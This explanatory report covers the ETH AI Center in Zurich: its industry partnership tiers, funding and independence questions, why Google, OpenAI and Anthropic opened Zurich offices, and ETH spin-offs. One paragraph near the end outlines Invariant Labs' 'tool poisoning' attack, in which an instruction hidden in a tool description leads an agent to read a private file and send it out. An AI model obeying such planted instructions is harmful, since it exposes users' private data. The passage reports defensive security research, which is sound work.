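# The ETH AI Center and the AI industry in Zurich

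## What is the ETH AI Center, and what do companies give and get there?

The ETH AI Center is the university-wide centre for artificial intelligence research at ETH Zurich, a public Swiss federal institute of technology founded in 1855. The Center opened in October 2020. It links professors from across ETH, runs a fellowship programme for young researchers, helps new companies start and sells partnerships to established ones.

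Several of the best-known AI companies have offices in Zurich, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These three are commonly called frontier labs because they train the most capable general AI models, in Google's case through its subsidiary Google DeepMind. They hire from ETH, support some of its research and send speakers to its events. People in Switzerland disagree about whether the country gains or loses from these ties. Some of the contact between the university and industry takes place at the Center under formal terms. Most public information about those terms comes from ETH, its partners and the region's promotion agency, which all have an interest in making the arrangement look good.

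### A small staff and a large membership

ETH Zurich opened the Center on 20 October 2020. According to its release, *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020), the core members were 29 professors from seven departments, all specialists in basic AI subjects such as machine learning, perception and language understanding. Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, became chairman and still heads the Center. The first executive director was Alexander Ilic, an entrepreneur who had run the Swiss branch of Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets.

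The plan also provided for associate members from every ETH department, and the Center grew quickly. By December 2021 it had about 102 professors from all 16 departments. The ETH AI Center's *Industry Partnership Lead* (2026), a job advertisement from April 2026, gives the current figures as over 110 professors and about 1,500 associated doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The Center's numbers vary slightly between texts. In October 2025 it claimed more than 120 professorships, a total that included five research groups from the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen.

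These figures count everyone affiliated with the Center. Most of the 1,500 work in their professors' research groups, and their departments would employ them even without the Center. The Center's own team is far smaller, at "20+ individuals" according to its 2025 advertisement for a head of operations. The Center also counts professors broadly. When ETH and EPFL founded a joint institute in 2024, they put the number of "AI-focused" professors in all of Switzerland at about 70, fewer than the ETH AI Center lists by itself. A professor of architecture or climate science who uses machine learning can be a member, and that breadth is part of what the Center offers companies. A company that joins gets access to a large network rather than to a single laboratory of 1,500 AI researchers.

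The fellows belong to the Center more fully, since they have their main office there. In December 2021 there were 17 doctoral and 8 postdoctoral fellows, and private donors and the Heidi Ras Stiftung, a foundation, paid for the programme, according to *Researchers looking into AI* (2021) by the ETH Zurich Foundation, the university's fundraising organisation. For 2026 the ETH AI Center (2025) offered five to eight new doctoral places. Applicants propose their own project, and two professors from different fields share the supervision equally. Pay starts at 73,100 francs a year and reaches 83,500 in the third year. In a separate call the ETH AI Center (2025) offered five to eight postdoctoral places, normally for two years, at 92,500 francs in the first year. Fellows can choose an "industry track" to gain practical experience, and some go on to work in industry. The first doctoral fellow to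 graduate, in February 2025, left for Google DeepMind in Zurich, according to the ETH AI Center (2025).

Five research topics in the fellowship programme's 2026 doctoral call are marked "supported by IBM Research", the computer company's research arm, which has a laboratory in Zurich. They include AI for quantum computing, very small models that handle both images and text, and AI agents that combine data from different places. The Center does not explain in the call what support IBM provides or whether IBM has any part in choosing the fellow.

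### How a company becomes a partner

The clearest account of how the Center works with companies comes from its job advertisements for salespeople. The ETH AI Center's *Partnership Manager*, an advertisement from late 2025, puts the new hire in charge of "the entire sales cycle", both for companies that approach the Center and for those it contacts first. The manager is "expected to hit sales targets" and also designs themed events and showcases that present the offer to several potential customers at once. A year earlier, the ETH AI Center (2024) also wanted its partnership manager to develop an "AI maturity" assessment, which grades how far a company has got with the technology, for existing and potential partners.

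A company joins by signing an agreement. In the Center's first programme, which had no levels, the company then had a kick-off meeting to look for possible projects, followed by workshops, events and a shared chat group. The present programme gives each member a single contact person, who introduces it to researchers. This helps because ETH has 16 departments and an outsider can easily spend months finding the right professor.

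After that, the Center tries to move the company along what it calls the "partner journey". In the April 2026 advertisement, this starts with first engagement, continues with the company becoming an "AI-native" organisation, and leads to working alongside ETH researchers with large-scale AI and open-source foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). The partnership lead sets goals with each partner and meets with them regularly, aiming to keep the partnership going for years.

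According to the same advertisement, the lead is to "drive revenue growth" in third-party funding, against targets that the Center tracks every month, quarter and year, and should be at ease "in a boardroom closing a six-figure collaboration". Six figures could be anything from 100,000 francs to just under a million, so the phrase only loosely indicates the size of the larger deals, but it is the nearest thing to a price that the Center has published. The membership fee and the contracts are not public. The post was for one year, with the intention to extend, which is a little odd because the partnerships are meant to last several years.

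### Three levels, shared with Lausanne

Companies that join the Center today also become part of a larger organisation, the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI). ETH Zurich and EPFL announced it on 3 October 2024, as The Swiss Times reported in *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024). SNAI is built on the two institutes' AI centres, whose executive directors, Ilic in Zurich and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche in Lausanne, run it together. Its main task is to run the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme the two federal institutes began in December 2023 to build open foundation models on Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 AI chips. The programme's best-known product is Apertus, an open large language model that ETH and EPFL developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

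Public money covers most of the visible cost. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, allocated 20 million francs to the initiative for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The two institutes and third parties contribute additional funds. The Board's allocation averages 5 million francs a year, excluding computing time. To match it, companies would have to sign at least six "six-figure" deals a year, and perhaps dozens.

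SNAI now offers companies three levels, which the Swiss AI Initiative's *Industry Partnerships* sets out.

| Level | For whom | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| SME Circle | Small and medium-sized companies | Help with using open models such as Apertus, teaching material, research updates, meetings online and at two conferences |
| SNAI membership | Companies that regard AI as a priority for their business | One contact person for ETH and EPFL, a presence at the conferences, access to students and researchers through challenges and projects, publicity as a member |
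| Strategic partnership | Companies that want to work with the institutes for several years | Everything in membership, a "research wallet", a plan for donations to fellowships, publicity as a strategic partner |

The two conferences are the AI+X Summit in Zurich and the Applied Machine Learning Days in Lausanne. SNAI does not define the "research wallet", but describes it on the same page as "jointly coordinated", so it is probably research money that the company provides and the two sides agree how to spend. In a November 2025 entry on a Swiss innovation platform, *SNAI Membership & Partnerships* (2025), the ETH AI Center explained the difference between the upper two levels more simply: a strategic partner also gets joint research projects.

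The most recent list, the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together*, has four companies under SNAI's name. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, is the strategic partner. The watchmaker Audemars Piguet, the private bank Julius Baer and Google are members. Earlier in 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative listed only Swisscom and Audemars Piguet, so the programme has been growing.

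Swisscom has been the most open about its reasons. When it joined, it said it wanted closer ties with research on large-scale generative AI and supercomputing, and would bring its own Swiss AI platform and data expertise. It also stressed Swiss "sovereignty", meaning that the country should be able to build and run such systems itself. It did not disclose how much money it would contribute. Audemars Piguet is looking at more everyday uses of AI, in manufacturing, operations and dealings with customers.

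### What changed from the first programme

The Center's earlier partnership programme had more partners. In an undated article, probably from 2022, the Greater Zurich Area, the agency that promotes the region to foreign companies, counted over 20 partners and listed 14. Those listed included the consultancy Ernst & Young, the German fashion retailer Zalando, a Liechtenstein bank, a payment card company, a law firm, a venture capital fund and several start-ups. Klaus Fuchs, who then ran the Center's work with industry, told the agency that a company suited the programme only if it wanted to do research itself and understood the scientific community. Some partners contributed something researchers could use, such as the anonymised data that the financial software company Contovista gave ETH. Fuchs also counted four research projects that had begun in 2021 with money from Innosuisse, the federal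 innovation agency.

One such partner is Alexander Thamm, a German data and AI consultancy with more than 500 employees, whose Swiss subsidiary joined in April 2024 (Alexander Thamm, 2024). The company got a single point of contact at ETH for all AI matters. In return, it agreed to contribute to joint projects, technical talks, the fellows' symposium, matchmaking events and that autumn's AI+X Summit, and to offer ETH graduates internships, jobs and joint master's and doctoral theses. Its managers said they wanted to establish the firm quickly in Switzerland and benefit from the Center's "excellent reputation and network". They also expected to work on projects with the Center's other partners, who are possible clients. The announcement does not mention a research question or a fee.

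That list is almost the same as what a SNAI member gets now. The contact person, conferences, access to students and publicity carried over, with Lausanne added. The newer elements are a separate circle for small companies and a level with a research budget for large ones. Fuchs's condition that a partner must want to do research now seems to apply only at the strategic level, while the sales material for everyone else is about helping companies adopt AI.

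The Center may have kept more of its partners than the fall from over 20 to four suggests. Several of the earlier partners were small firms of the kind the SME Circle is for, and SNAI does not name the circle's members. Some older agreements may also still be running, since the Center referred in late 2025 to an "ETH AI Center industry membership base" alongside SNAI's. But a company considering joining can see only the four named partners, and this short list helps to explain the tone of the job advertisements.

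### Gifts, doctoral support and talks

A company can deal with the Center without a partnership, and Google has used several routes at once. *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), in the trade magazine Netzwoche, cites a report by the newspaper NZZ that Google gave the Center 500,000 francs in 2026. Google also gave three doctoral researchers at ETH money and mentors. At 2026 pay rates, one doctoral fellow's salary is 234,900 francs over three years, so the gift to the Center would cover only a little more than two fellows, before the employer's other costs. Google is also a SNAI member, and its charity, Google.org, has funded AI research in Switzerland. According to the NZZ, the company also recruits at the hackathons and meetings of a student club on the Zurich campus.

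A donor gets nothing in return, according to the ETH Zurich Foundation's *Information for ETH professors*, whereas a company that wants research done for it must negotiate a research agreement with ETH's Research Contracts Office. Since October 2024, the foundation has asked donors to add about 10% of a project's direct costs towards ETH's overheads. A strategic partnership with SNAI can combine the two types of funding, since it includes a research wallet and a plan for donations.

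Anthropic has had a different kind of contact with the Center, through a panel at the Center's offices. *Working on Frontier AI Research*, the Center's announcement, lists three speakers from Anthropic, Bobby He, Neil Houlsby and Sotiris Anagnostidis, and two from ETH, Thomas Hofmann and Imanol Schlag. Two of the Anthropic speakers were ETH alumni. The programme covered current research at Anthropic and ETH, the speakers' routes from university to industry, and "opportunities for the ETH AI Center community". The event filled up, and the Center opened a waiting list. EPFL's AI centre held a similar event in May 2026, an online talk for EPFL members only about Anthropic's programme for scientists (*AI Center x Anthropic Impact Talk*, 2026). A company that wants to hire may gain more from speaking to doctoral researchers at such events than from being listed as a partner.

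### Does the money steer the research?

Concern about company money in Swiss universities predates the Center. In an essay on academic freedom, Manuela Hugentobler described sponsorship agreements that university leaders and large companies negotiate in secret. She argued that the authorities encourage these agreements, because universities that raise more private money also get more federal subsidy. The usual example is the University of Zurich, where the bank UBS funds an economics centre and details came out only after long legal disputes. The UBS centre's director answered critics by pointing out that he had published studies critical of banks. A contributor to the 2024 bulletin of SAGW, the Swiss academy of humanities and social sciences, replied that independence isn't so simple, and that people must also be able to see that science is free.

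Under the Federal Act of 4 October 1991 on the Federal Institutes of Technology, ETH may use third-party money only where this is compatible with its remit. The Swiss Federal Council (2014) added by ordinance that accepting the money must be compatible with the institutes' independence. ETH Zurich (2022) states in its integrity guidelines that scientists freely choose their research goals and methods. They must disclose who funds them, and paying for a study does not make anyone an author of it.

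The rules on gifts are about as protective as written rules can be. Under the ETH Zurich Foundation's *Code of Conduct*, a donor gains no influence over researchers and no right to own, publish or exploit their results, and takes no part in choosing scholarship holders or professors. If ETH follows its rules, Google's 500,000 francs bought the company goodwill and some visibility among people it would like to hire. The code is weaker on openness. The foundation may disclose the content of a donation agreement but does not have to, and donors can ask not to be named publicly.

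Research contracts leave companies more room to negotiate. ETH's guidelines tell scientists to publish all their results unless a confidentiality, legal or contractual obligation prevents it, so a company can bargain for limits on publication. Ownership is also negotiable. Staff must report inventions and software to ETH transfer, the university's technology transfer office. Under the principles of swiTT, the Swiss technology transfer association, the university owns what its staff produce, and a contract settles the partner's rights. In a September 2025 presentation, ETH Zurich (2025) listed the possible outcomes for software from a project with industry, which range from full open-source release, through publishing the research while the software stays closed, to keeping everything proprietary.

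Contract terms vary widely at EPFL, the other half of SNAI. Researchers who receive a gift from a company may publish without restriction. If a company orders a service, such as a measurement or a test, EPFL does not count the work as research. For such services, the company owns the data, nobody may publish without its approval, and EPFL adds 60% to the direct costs.

These rules don't deal well with the choice of topic, which is probably where company money has the most effect. IBM can have some influence on the Center's research without forbidding a publication or picking a fellow, because five topics of interest to it appear in a call for five to eight doctoral places, though applicants can propose others. A jointly coordinated research wallet is designed to give the partner a say in the choice of topic. This influence may well be harmless, since very small models and data integration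 are respectable subjects and a university that wants its work used has to hear what companies need. But an outsider can't check how far it goes without seeing the agreements. The University of Zurich has published a list of its third-party funders and their beneficiaries since 2019, as it explains in *Transparency*. At the ETH AI Center and SNAI, the public can see the partners' names and the general rules, but not the sums or the clauses on publication and ownership.

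## How did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic come to do research in Zurich?

Google opened its Zurich office in 2004, according to the Greater Zurich Area, a promotion agency. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs two decades later, and both started with researchers from Google DeepMind who already lived in the area.

### Google, from 2004 to the 2026 exit offers

Google added a machine learning research group to its Zurich office in June 2016. According to *Zurich calling*, a Google blog post from 2017, the group focused on recognising and producing natural speech, and its work went into Google Assistant, Google Photos and Google Translate. The office was already Google's largest development centre outside the United States, with teams for Search, Maps, Calendar, YouTube and Gmail. Google also wanted it to be the European base for its machine learning research.

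In the same post, Google said it had over 2,000 staff from 75 countries in Zurich. It had just expanded into new offices next to the main station, which gave it room for 5,000. It also said it was working on research partnerships with universities, including ETH and EPFL, in machine learning, machine perception and computer systems.

Google has since grown to about that size. It had about 5,000 staff in Switzerland in November 2026, according to *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026), which is based on Reuters reporting. The promotion agency gives "over 5,000" for Zurich alone. Both figures include all staff, from advertising to engineering, and most of these employees are probably not AI researchers.

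Google laid off more than 200 people in Switzerland in 2023, and staff protested and walked out. In mid-June 2026 it offered employees in several Swiss divisions one month's pay for each year worked, up to a full year's salary, to leave voluntarily. The first to accept left in August. At least four people signed up in one team of roughly 50, but IT Reseller's *Google weitet freiwilliges Abfindungsprogramm auch auf die Schweiz aus* (2026) notes that the total is unknown. Google confirmed to Reuters that it had extended the programme to more countries, but the Swiss details came from three unnamed people. *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries* (Mion, 2026) connects the offers to heavy spending on AI, which has weighed on the share price of Google's parent company.

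The three people also told Reuters that the Swiss offer excluded Google DeepMind. Google has therefore offered to pay some Zurich staff to leave, but not the AI researchers its competitors have been trying to hire.

### OpenAI's three researchers

OpenAI announced its Zurich office in a press release on 4 December 2024, promising that three leading AI researchers would work there, according to The Swiss Times' *Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024). The three were Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, all from Google DeepMind in Zurich. The Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich* reports that they would lead the new office, according to an internal memo published by Wired. OpenAI already had offices in London, Dublin, Paris and Brussels when it announced the Zurich one.

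The three researchers OpenAI hired from Google DeepMind had worked together for several years on computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work* credits them with progress in making vision models larger and with developing the Vision Transformer. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, and its inventors designed it for text. The Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Because the same kind of network can handle both pictures and text, it is easier to combine them in one system. OpenAI hired the researchers to work on such systems, which are called multimodal. Its announcement, quoted in Heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*, described the three as leading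 researchers in this field.

They left less than seven months later. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired all three for a new "superintelligence" team. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that they had left, according to DealStreetAsia's *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence team'*. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) reports that Beyer then confirmed on X that they were joining Meta. Beyer also said he would stay in Zurich, and he denied receiving a signing bonus of 100 million dollars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned that sum in public, though not about these three in particular. Meta's chief technology officer told staff that only a few senior people got offers on that scale and that these weren't simple cash bonuses.

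It is unclear who works at OpenAI's Zurich office in 2026, or what they work on. OpenAI's announcement of the office centred on its three founders and their speciality, multimodal research. They have since left, so the company may have dropped that plan. In an undated overview, the promotion agency describes the office as "rapidly growing" and says it recruits from neighbouring technology companies, but gives no headcount and doesn't mention that the founders left.

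### Anthropic's office

Anthropic chose Zurich at about the same time. The Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* dates the announcement to November 2024. The company then hired Neil Houlsby from Google DeepMind to lead the office, which opened in early 2025. Houlsby had lived in the Zurich region for more than ten years and, like OpenAI's three recruits, was known for work on computer vision. All four had helped write the 2020 Google paper that introduced the Vision Transformer.

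Anthropic's Zurich office grew slowly at first. In November 2026, about 20 people said on LinkedIn that they worked on AI development there, and about half of them had joined in the previous six months. This count excludes staff who aren't on LinkedIn or who do other work, so the total could be somewhat higher.

Anthropic offers very high salaries to attract AI engineers and researchers to Zurich. In spring 2026 it advertised posts there at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year, according to *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026), which takes the figures from the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger. The average Swiss AI engineer earns about 113,600 francs, according to a job portal. The bottom of Anthropic's range is three times what a postdoctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center earns in the first year. In November the company was again recruiting AI engineers and researchers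 in Zurich, but did not state the pay.

Anthropic also seems to be planning for a much larger team. In late November 2026 the Tages-Anzeiger reported that the company had rented about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, formerly Zurich's main post office, on the river Limmat. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025), which the magazine updated when the news came out. The report is probably right, and it has some indirect support from the property consultancy Colliers, which had announced earlier that month that an international technology company was taking about 2,500 square metres in the same building. But Colliers didn't name the company, and nobody has officially confirmed the tenant, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich*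 (2026).

Property specialists estimate that the space would hold about 150 workplaces. Benn reported this as a plan by Anthropic to create 150 jobs, but the company hasn't said how many people it wants to employ there. The Tages-Anzeiger estimated the rent at about two million francs a year, based on the 800 francs per square metre that Colliers had advertised for smaller spaces in the building. At that price, each of 150 desks would cost about 13,000 francs a year, very little compared with the salaries. The offices should be ready in the first half of 2027.

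Less is known about what the team researches. The promotion agency wrote that it would focus on "advancing large-scale AI models' safe and responsible development". That could describe almost anything Anthropic does, because the company presents its whole business as building safe and reliable AI. It is unclear whether anyone on the team does safety research in the narrower sense, such as testing whether a model deceives its users or finding ways to stop it from doing so. Houlsby's background is in machine learning and vision, which suggests at least some work on making models more capable, but a manager's earlier papers are weak evidence of what a team of 20 works on.

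### The other technology companies

IBM has had a research laboratory in Rüschlikon, just outside Zurich, since 1956, long before any of them arrived. The Greater Zurich Area agency dates Microsoft's Swiss headquarters to 2006 and Meta's arrival to 2017, when Meta began to work on privacy and cryptography. Microsoft's AI division has also been building up an office since 2024. Sources disagree about when Nvidia arrived. The agency says that Nvidia set up a research lab in 2008, while Swissinfo's *How US heavyweights can help grow the Swiss AI sector*, from late 2024, says that it arrived about 2022 by buying Animatico, a Zurich start-up. Both could be partly right if Nvidia started with a small lab and expanded it with the purchase. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Apple had hired several AI specialists from Google for a "secret European lab in Zurich", which the agency still treats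 as a rumour. Apple and Meta have both taken new offices in the city since then, according to Inside IT.

### Why Zurich?

The companies' own explanations are short and flattering. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, called Zurich "a leading European technology center". Anthropic called it a "top hub for research talent", and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, spoke of a "global center of excellence for AI research". A company might say such things about any city where it opens an office. Still, in these statements they praised researchers and technology, and did not mention law, taxes or neutrality.

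The presence of Google's researchers best explains why OpenAI and Anthropic came to Zurich. Both companies already had offices in London and Dublin and could have expanded there, but each opened an office in the city where the people it wanted were already working for Google. Apple reportedly did the same. Beyer's case is especially clear, because he changed employers twice in under a year and said he would stay in Zurich. The presence of these researchers can't explain why Google itself came.

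ETH, the explanation Zurich's promoters like best, played a less direct part than they suggest. The four researchers who started the OpenAI and Anthropic offices did their doctorates elsewhere, Beyer in Aachen, Kolesnikov near Vienna, Zhai in Beijing and Houlsby in Cambridge, and then all worked for Google in Zurich. ETH seems to matter more once an office exists and needs to grow. Anthropic's speakers at the ETH AI Center included two ETH alumni, and the Center's first doctoral graduate joined Google DeepMind. Houlsby told the agency that you can meet AI researchers over a beer in Zurich if you are near ETH. ETH may also have helped to bring Google to the city. In its 2017 post the company mentioned research partnerships with ETH and EPFL, and Zurich's mayor, Corine Mauch, listed the nearby universities among the city's attractions. But that was 13 years after Google arrived, so it's weak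 evidence about the original decision.

Lausanne has the same national laws and neutrality as Zurich, and it also lies on a lake. It has a strong technical university, EPFL, whose AI centre had about 1,000 students and postdoctoral researchers in late 2024. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both went to Zurich. Marcel Salathé, a co-director of the EPFL centre, told Swissinfo that he hoped the new arrivals would spread to the French-speaking part of the country. Zurich is bigger and has more companies of every kind, so Google's presence isn't the only difference between the two cities. Still, the comparison suggests that a strong technical university and Swiss conditions weren't enough to attract the two companies.

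The prospect of lighter regulation may have made Zurich a little more attractive, but it is a weaker explanation and seems unlikely to have decided the matter. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and Switzerland, which is not a member, could write lighter rules. Hans Gersbach, an economist and co-director of the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, argued that year that the Act makes very high demands on firms, and that Switzerland could become a global AI hub if it regulated more lightly. But when OpenAI and Anthropic announced their Zurich offices, the Swiss communications ministry had not yet delivered its recommendations on how to respond to the Act, so the companies couldn't know what rules they would get. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so an office in Zurich doesn't exempt them. And OpenAI had already opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Brussels,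 all inside the EU.

There is even less evidence that neutrality was a motive. The promotion agency lists it as an advantage, alongside strong intellectual property protection and business-friendly rules. *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (Zhang, 2026) treats it as both an advantage and a drawback. Switzerland was just as neutral before OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices there, so neutrality can't explain the timing. At most, it is part of the general stability that makes the country an easy place to do business.

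Quality of life hasn't changed much either, but it fits the evidence better because it affects where researchers are willing to live. Houlsby, who likes to cycle around the lake, had stayed in the region for over a decade before Anthropic hired him. People who have settled in Zurich may turn down a job that requires moving to San Francisco or London, and a company that wants them badly enough will then open an office where they are.

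## What have companies founded from ETH added?

ETH trains people whom the foreign laboratories hire, and it also produces companies. It has recognised more than 660 since 1973, in fields from biotechnology to travel booking. About a quarter of the recent ones involve AI. A few have raised large sums, and foreign companies have bought several of the best known.

### What ETH recognises, and what founders get

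Until 2025 ETH had one label, ETH Spin-off, for companies whose business rests on ETH research findings. New rules that year added a second, ETH Start-up, for companies founded by ETH members that draw on what the founders learned there as students or employees but don't rely on ETH research results. ETH calls both kinds ETH Ventures (ETH release *ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies*, 2026). The label has little to do with how technical a company is. Kalligo Medical, which benefited early from ETH's support for start-ups, is developing a prosthetic socket that adjusts itself as the wearer's limb changes volume during the day.

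ETH owns the patents and software its staff produce, so a spin-off usually needs a licence from the university before it can sell products that use them. An ETH team advises founders on licences and assesses whether a company qualifies as a spin-off, according to the ETH Board's *How the ETH start-up ecosystem works*. In 2025 ETH adopted its first policy on equity and licensing, and founders can now choose an express licence on standard terms. Bär & Karrer (2025), the law firm that advised ETH on the policy, calls it "founder-friendly", though that depends on the fees and on any shares ETH takes in return.

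ETH's direct support is generous but reaches few people. Each year 12 to 15 researchers receive 150,000 francs each, 18 months of coaching, and the use of laboratories, offices and computers. Donors pay for this, including at most 2.25 million francs a year in grants. The bank UBS supports a newer programme for ETH Start-ups, UPortunity, which offers a monthly salary, a project budget, workspace and mentors. Founders can also find money elsewhere. In 2023 ETH spin-offs received 47 million francs in grants without their owners giving up shares, according to Sciena's *ETH spin-offs*.

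When the ETH AI Center opened in 2020, the Greater Zurich Area agency reported a plan for it to become an incubator that would give AI start-ups workspace and advice. ETH's yearly counts don't separate out the companies the Center has helped, so it is hard to say what the incubator has added to the university's other programmes. City AM's *Switzerland vies to become Europe’s AI hub* wrongly credits the Center with 471 AI start-ups since 1996, which is 24 years before it opened. That number is probably close to the total for ETH spin-offs in all fields over those years.

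### How many companies work on AI?

The number of companies founded from ETH each year was rising long before the current AI boom. ETH averaged 13 spin-offs a year from 2000 to 2010 and 24 a year over the next decade, according to *ETH spin-off machine running at full speed*. The 2024 figures come from the ETH Board's *Start-up boom thriving*.

| Year | New companies | Companies in AI | Investment in ETH companies of any age |
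|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43 spin-offs | 12 with "clear links to AI" | About 340 million francs (worked out from the 2024 growth rate) |
| 2024 | 37 spin-offs | 10 in AI and machine learning | 425 million francs in 42 rounds |
| 2025 | 24 spin-offs and 22 start-ups | No separate count | 540 million francs in 41 rounds |

The 46 companies that ETH presented as a record for 2025 include 24 spin-offs and 22 start-ups, whereas the 2024 total of 37 counted only spin-offs. Only some of the 22 start-ups would have counted as spin-offs under the old rules, so the comparable figure for 2025 is somewhere between 24 and 46. That could be well above or well below the 2024 total.

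The number of AI companies among the new ventures of 2025 is also uncertain. ETH put 26% of the ventures, or about 12, under "Technology & Software", which includes AI and machine learning but also other software. Some companies that use AI are probably in other categories. For example, Mynerva, a 2025 spin-off, makes an AI-powered sock that stimulates the nerves of people with diabetic nerve damage, and it could easily count as medical technology.

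The three figures represent 28%, 27% and 26% of each year's new companies. The definitions differ, so the figures can't show a trend, but they don't support the "surge in AI companies" that ETH announced.

ETH found that 93% of its spin-offs were still active after five years, and that 519 of the 530 active at the end of 2024 operated in Switzerland. A company with its head office abroad can count as operating in Switzerland if it has a branch in Zurich. The spin-offs create more than 30 jobs each on average, according to an ETH study cited by DUZ Magazin (2023), a German higher-education magazine.

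### Where the 540 million francs went

Financing rounds for companies founded from ETH averaged about 13 million francs in 2025, but the median was at most 10 million, since only 12 of the 41 rounds exceeded that amount. The three largest, by Auterion (103 million), Beekeeper (about 34 million) and DeepJudge (about 33 million), made up nearly a third of the total. Without them, the average falls to just under 10 million.

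Auterion's round alone was almost as large as the whole increase over 2024. A few companies also raised much of the money in earlier years. In 2024, two companies outside AI, Bright Peak Therapeutics and the carbon-storage firm Neustark, together raised about a third of the total. In 2022, investors put about 1.2 billion francs into ETH spin-offs, more than twice the 2025 total, and roughly half of that was probably one round by Climeworks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. A single company can change the yearly total so much that a 27% rise is weak evidence of how ETH companies in general are doing.

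The three leaders of 2025 are also quite different businesses. DeepJudge is the closest to AI research. Its founders did their doctorates in Thomas Hofmann's machine learning group at ETH, and its software searches a law firm's own documents. Beekeeper makes an app that employers use to reach staff who don't work at a desk. In July 2025 it merged with LumApps, a French software company, and ETH values the combined business at 860 million francs.

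Auterion grew out of a student project that Lorenz Meier began at ETH in 2008, in Marc Pollefeys's computer vision group. He set out to build a drone that could steer by camera, and its autopilot software became a widely used open-source project. Auterion sells software built on it to drone makers and armed forces. The company still has engineers in Zurich, but its head office is now in Arlington, Virginia, near the Pentagon. ETH can fairly count Auterion as a product of its research, but the 103 million francs is less clearly an investment in Zurich.

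### From laboratory to buyer

Dacuda is an older example of a sale. Alexander Ilic, later the AI Center's executive director, founded it as an ETH spin-off. Its first well-known product was software for a computer mouse that scanned a page as the user moved it across the paper. The software worked out the mouse's position from the images and stitched them together. A headset has to solve a similar problem in three dimensions to keep a virtual object fixed in a real room. The headset maker Magic Leap bought Dacuda's 3D business in 2017. About five years later, Nvidia bought Animatico, which made animated characters that talked to customers.

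Several companies that test or secure software, including AI systems, came out of ETH professor Martin Vechev's laboratory. The first, DeepCode, used machine learning to find mistakes in computer code. Snyk, a security company based in Boston, bought DeepCode in 2020 and built the technology into its own product.

That same year Vechev founded LatticeFlow AI with Petar Tsankov and Pavol Bielik, two researchers from the laboratory, and Andreas Krause, the AI Center's chairman. The company's first tools looked for the conditions under which a model fails, such as a kind of image it regularly gets wrong. In 2024 it published COMPL-AI with ETH and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute. COMPL-AI turns the broad principles in the EU's AI Act, such as robustness and fairness, into technical requirements and assigns tests to each one. A model gets a score between 0 and 1 on each requirement. The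 first results covered 12 language models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and showed weaknesses in resistance to attack and in fairness. The scores can't prove that a model complies with the law, because the tests measure only part of what the Act requires. But they gave companies something concrete to check while the official technical standards were not ready.

Invariant Labs, a later company from Vechev's laboratory, worked on AI agents, which can read files, send messages and use other programs. In April 2025 it described an attack called "tool poisoning". An agent relies on a written description of what each tool does, which the user often doesn't see in full. An attacker can hide an instruction there, for example to read a private file and send its contents with the next request. The model may follow the instruction because it receives the description and the user's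 request as one stretch of text. Invariant built a scanner that looks for such descriptions and a filter that blocks forbidden actions. The American firm Snyk, which already owned another of the laboratory's companies, bought Invariant in June 2025.

These are probably ETH's clearest contributions to making AI safer through business. But they deal with security and testing, not the harder question of whether a very capable model has aims its makers didn't intend.

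### Little capital and foreign buyers

Critics argue that Switzerland pays for excellent research and lets others collect the profits. Joel Niklaus, of the AI company Hugging Face, and John Hucker, a financial strategist, made a version of this argument in a blog post, which Startupticker reported in *Data-Driven Analysis of Switzerland as an AI Hub*. In their comparison of countries, Switzerland does very well on measures such as publications and researchers per head, but its companies receive little capital and are often sold to foreign buyers.

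The figures on AI investment support the first half of the complaint. GGBA, the agency that promotes western Switzerland, reports in *Switzerland tops the 2026 Stanford AI Index for AI talent density* (2026) that Stanford's index ranks the country first in the world for AI researchers and developers per head, but 14th for private AI funding, with 4.73 billion dollars since 2013. Sweden had 8.24 billion and Israel 18.54 billion, though neither has many more people than Switzerland. Switzerland was already behind in a December 2023 Startupticker report quoted by Swissinfo, which found that hardly any country had a lower median investment in AI companies and that Israeli firms in two comparable categories had attracted ten times as much money. These figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed since, because the two studies measured different things.

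Swiss companies do better when the comparison includes other research-based technology. Switzerland invests 1,470 dollars per head in "deep tech", which includes robotics and biotechnology as well as AI, and ranks first in Europe, according to *Switzerland confirms its leading position in deep tech*, an article by USI, the university in Lugano, on the Swiss Deep Tech Report 2026. So the shortage may partly be of AI software companies that investors want to back, rather than of money for Swiss science in general.

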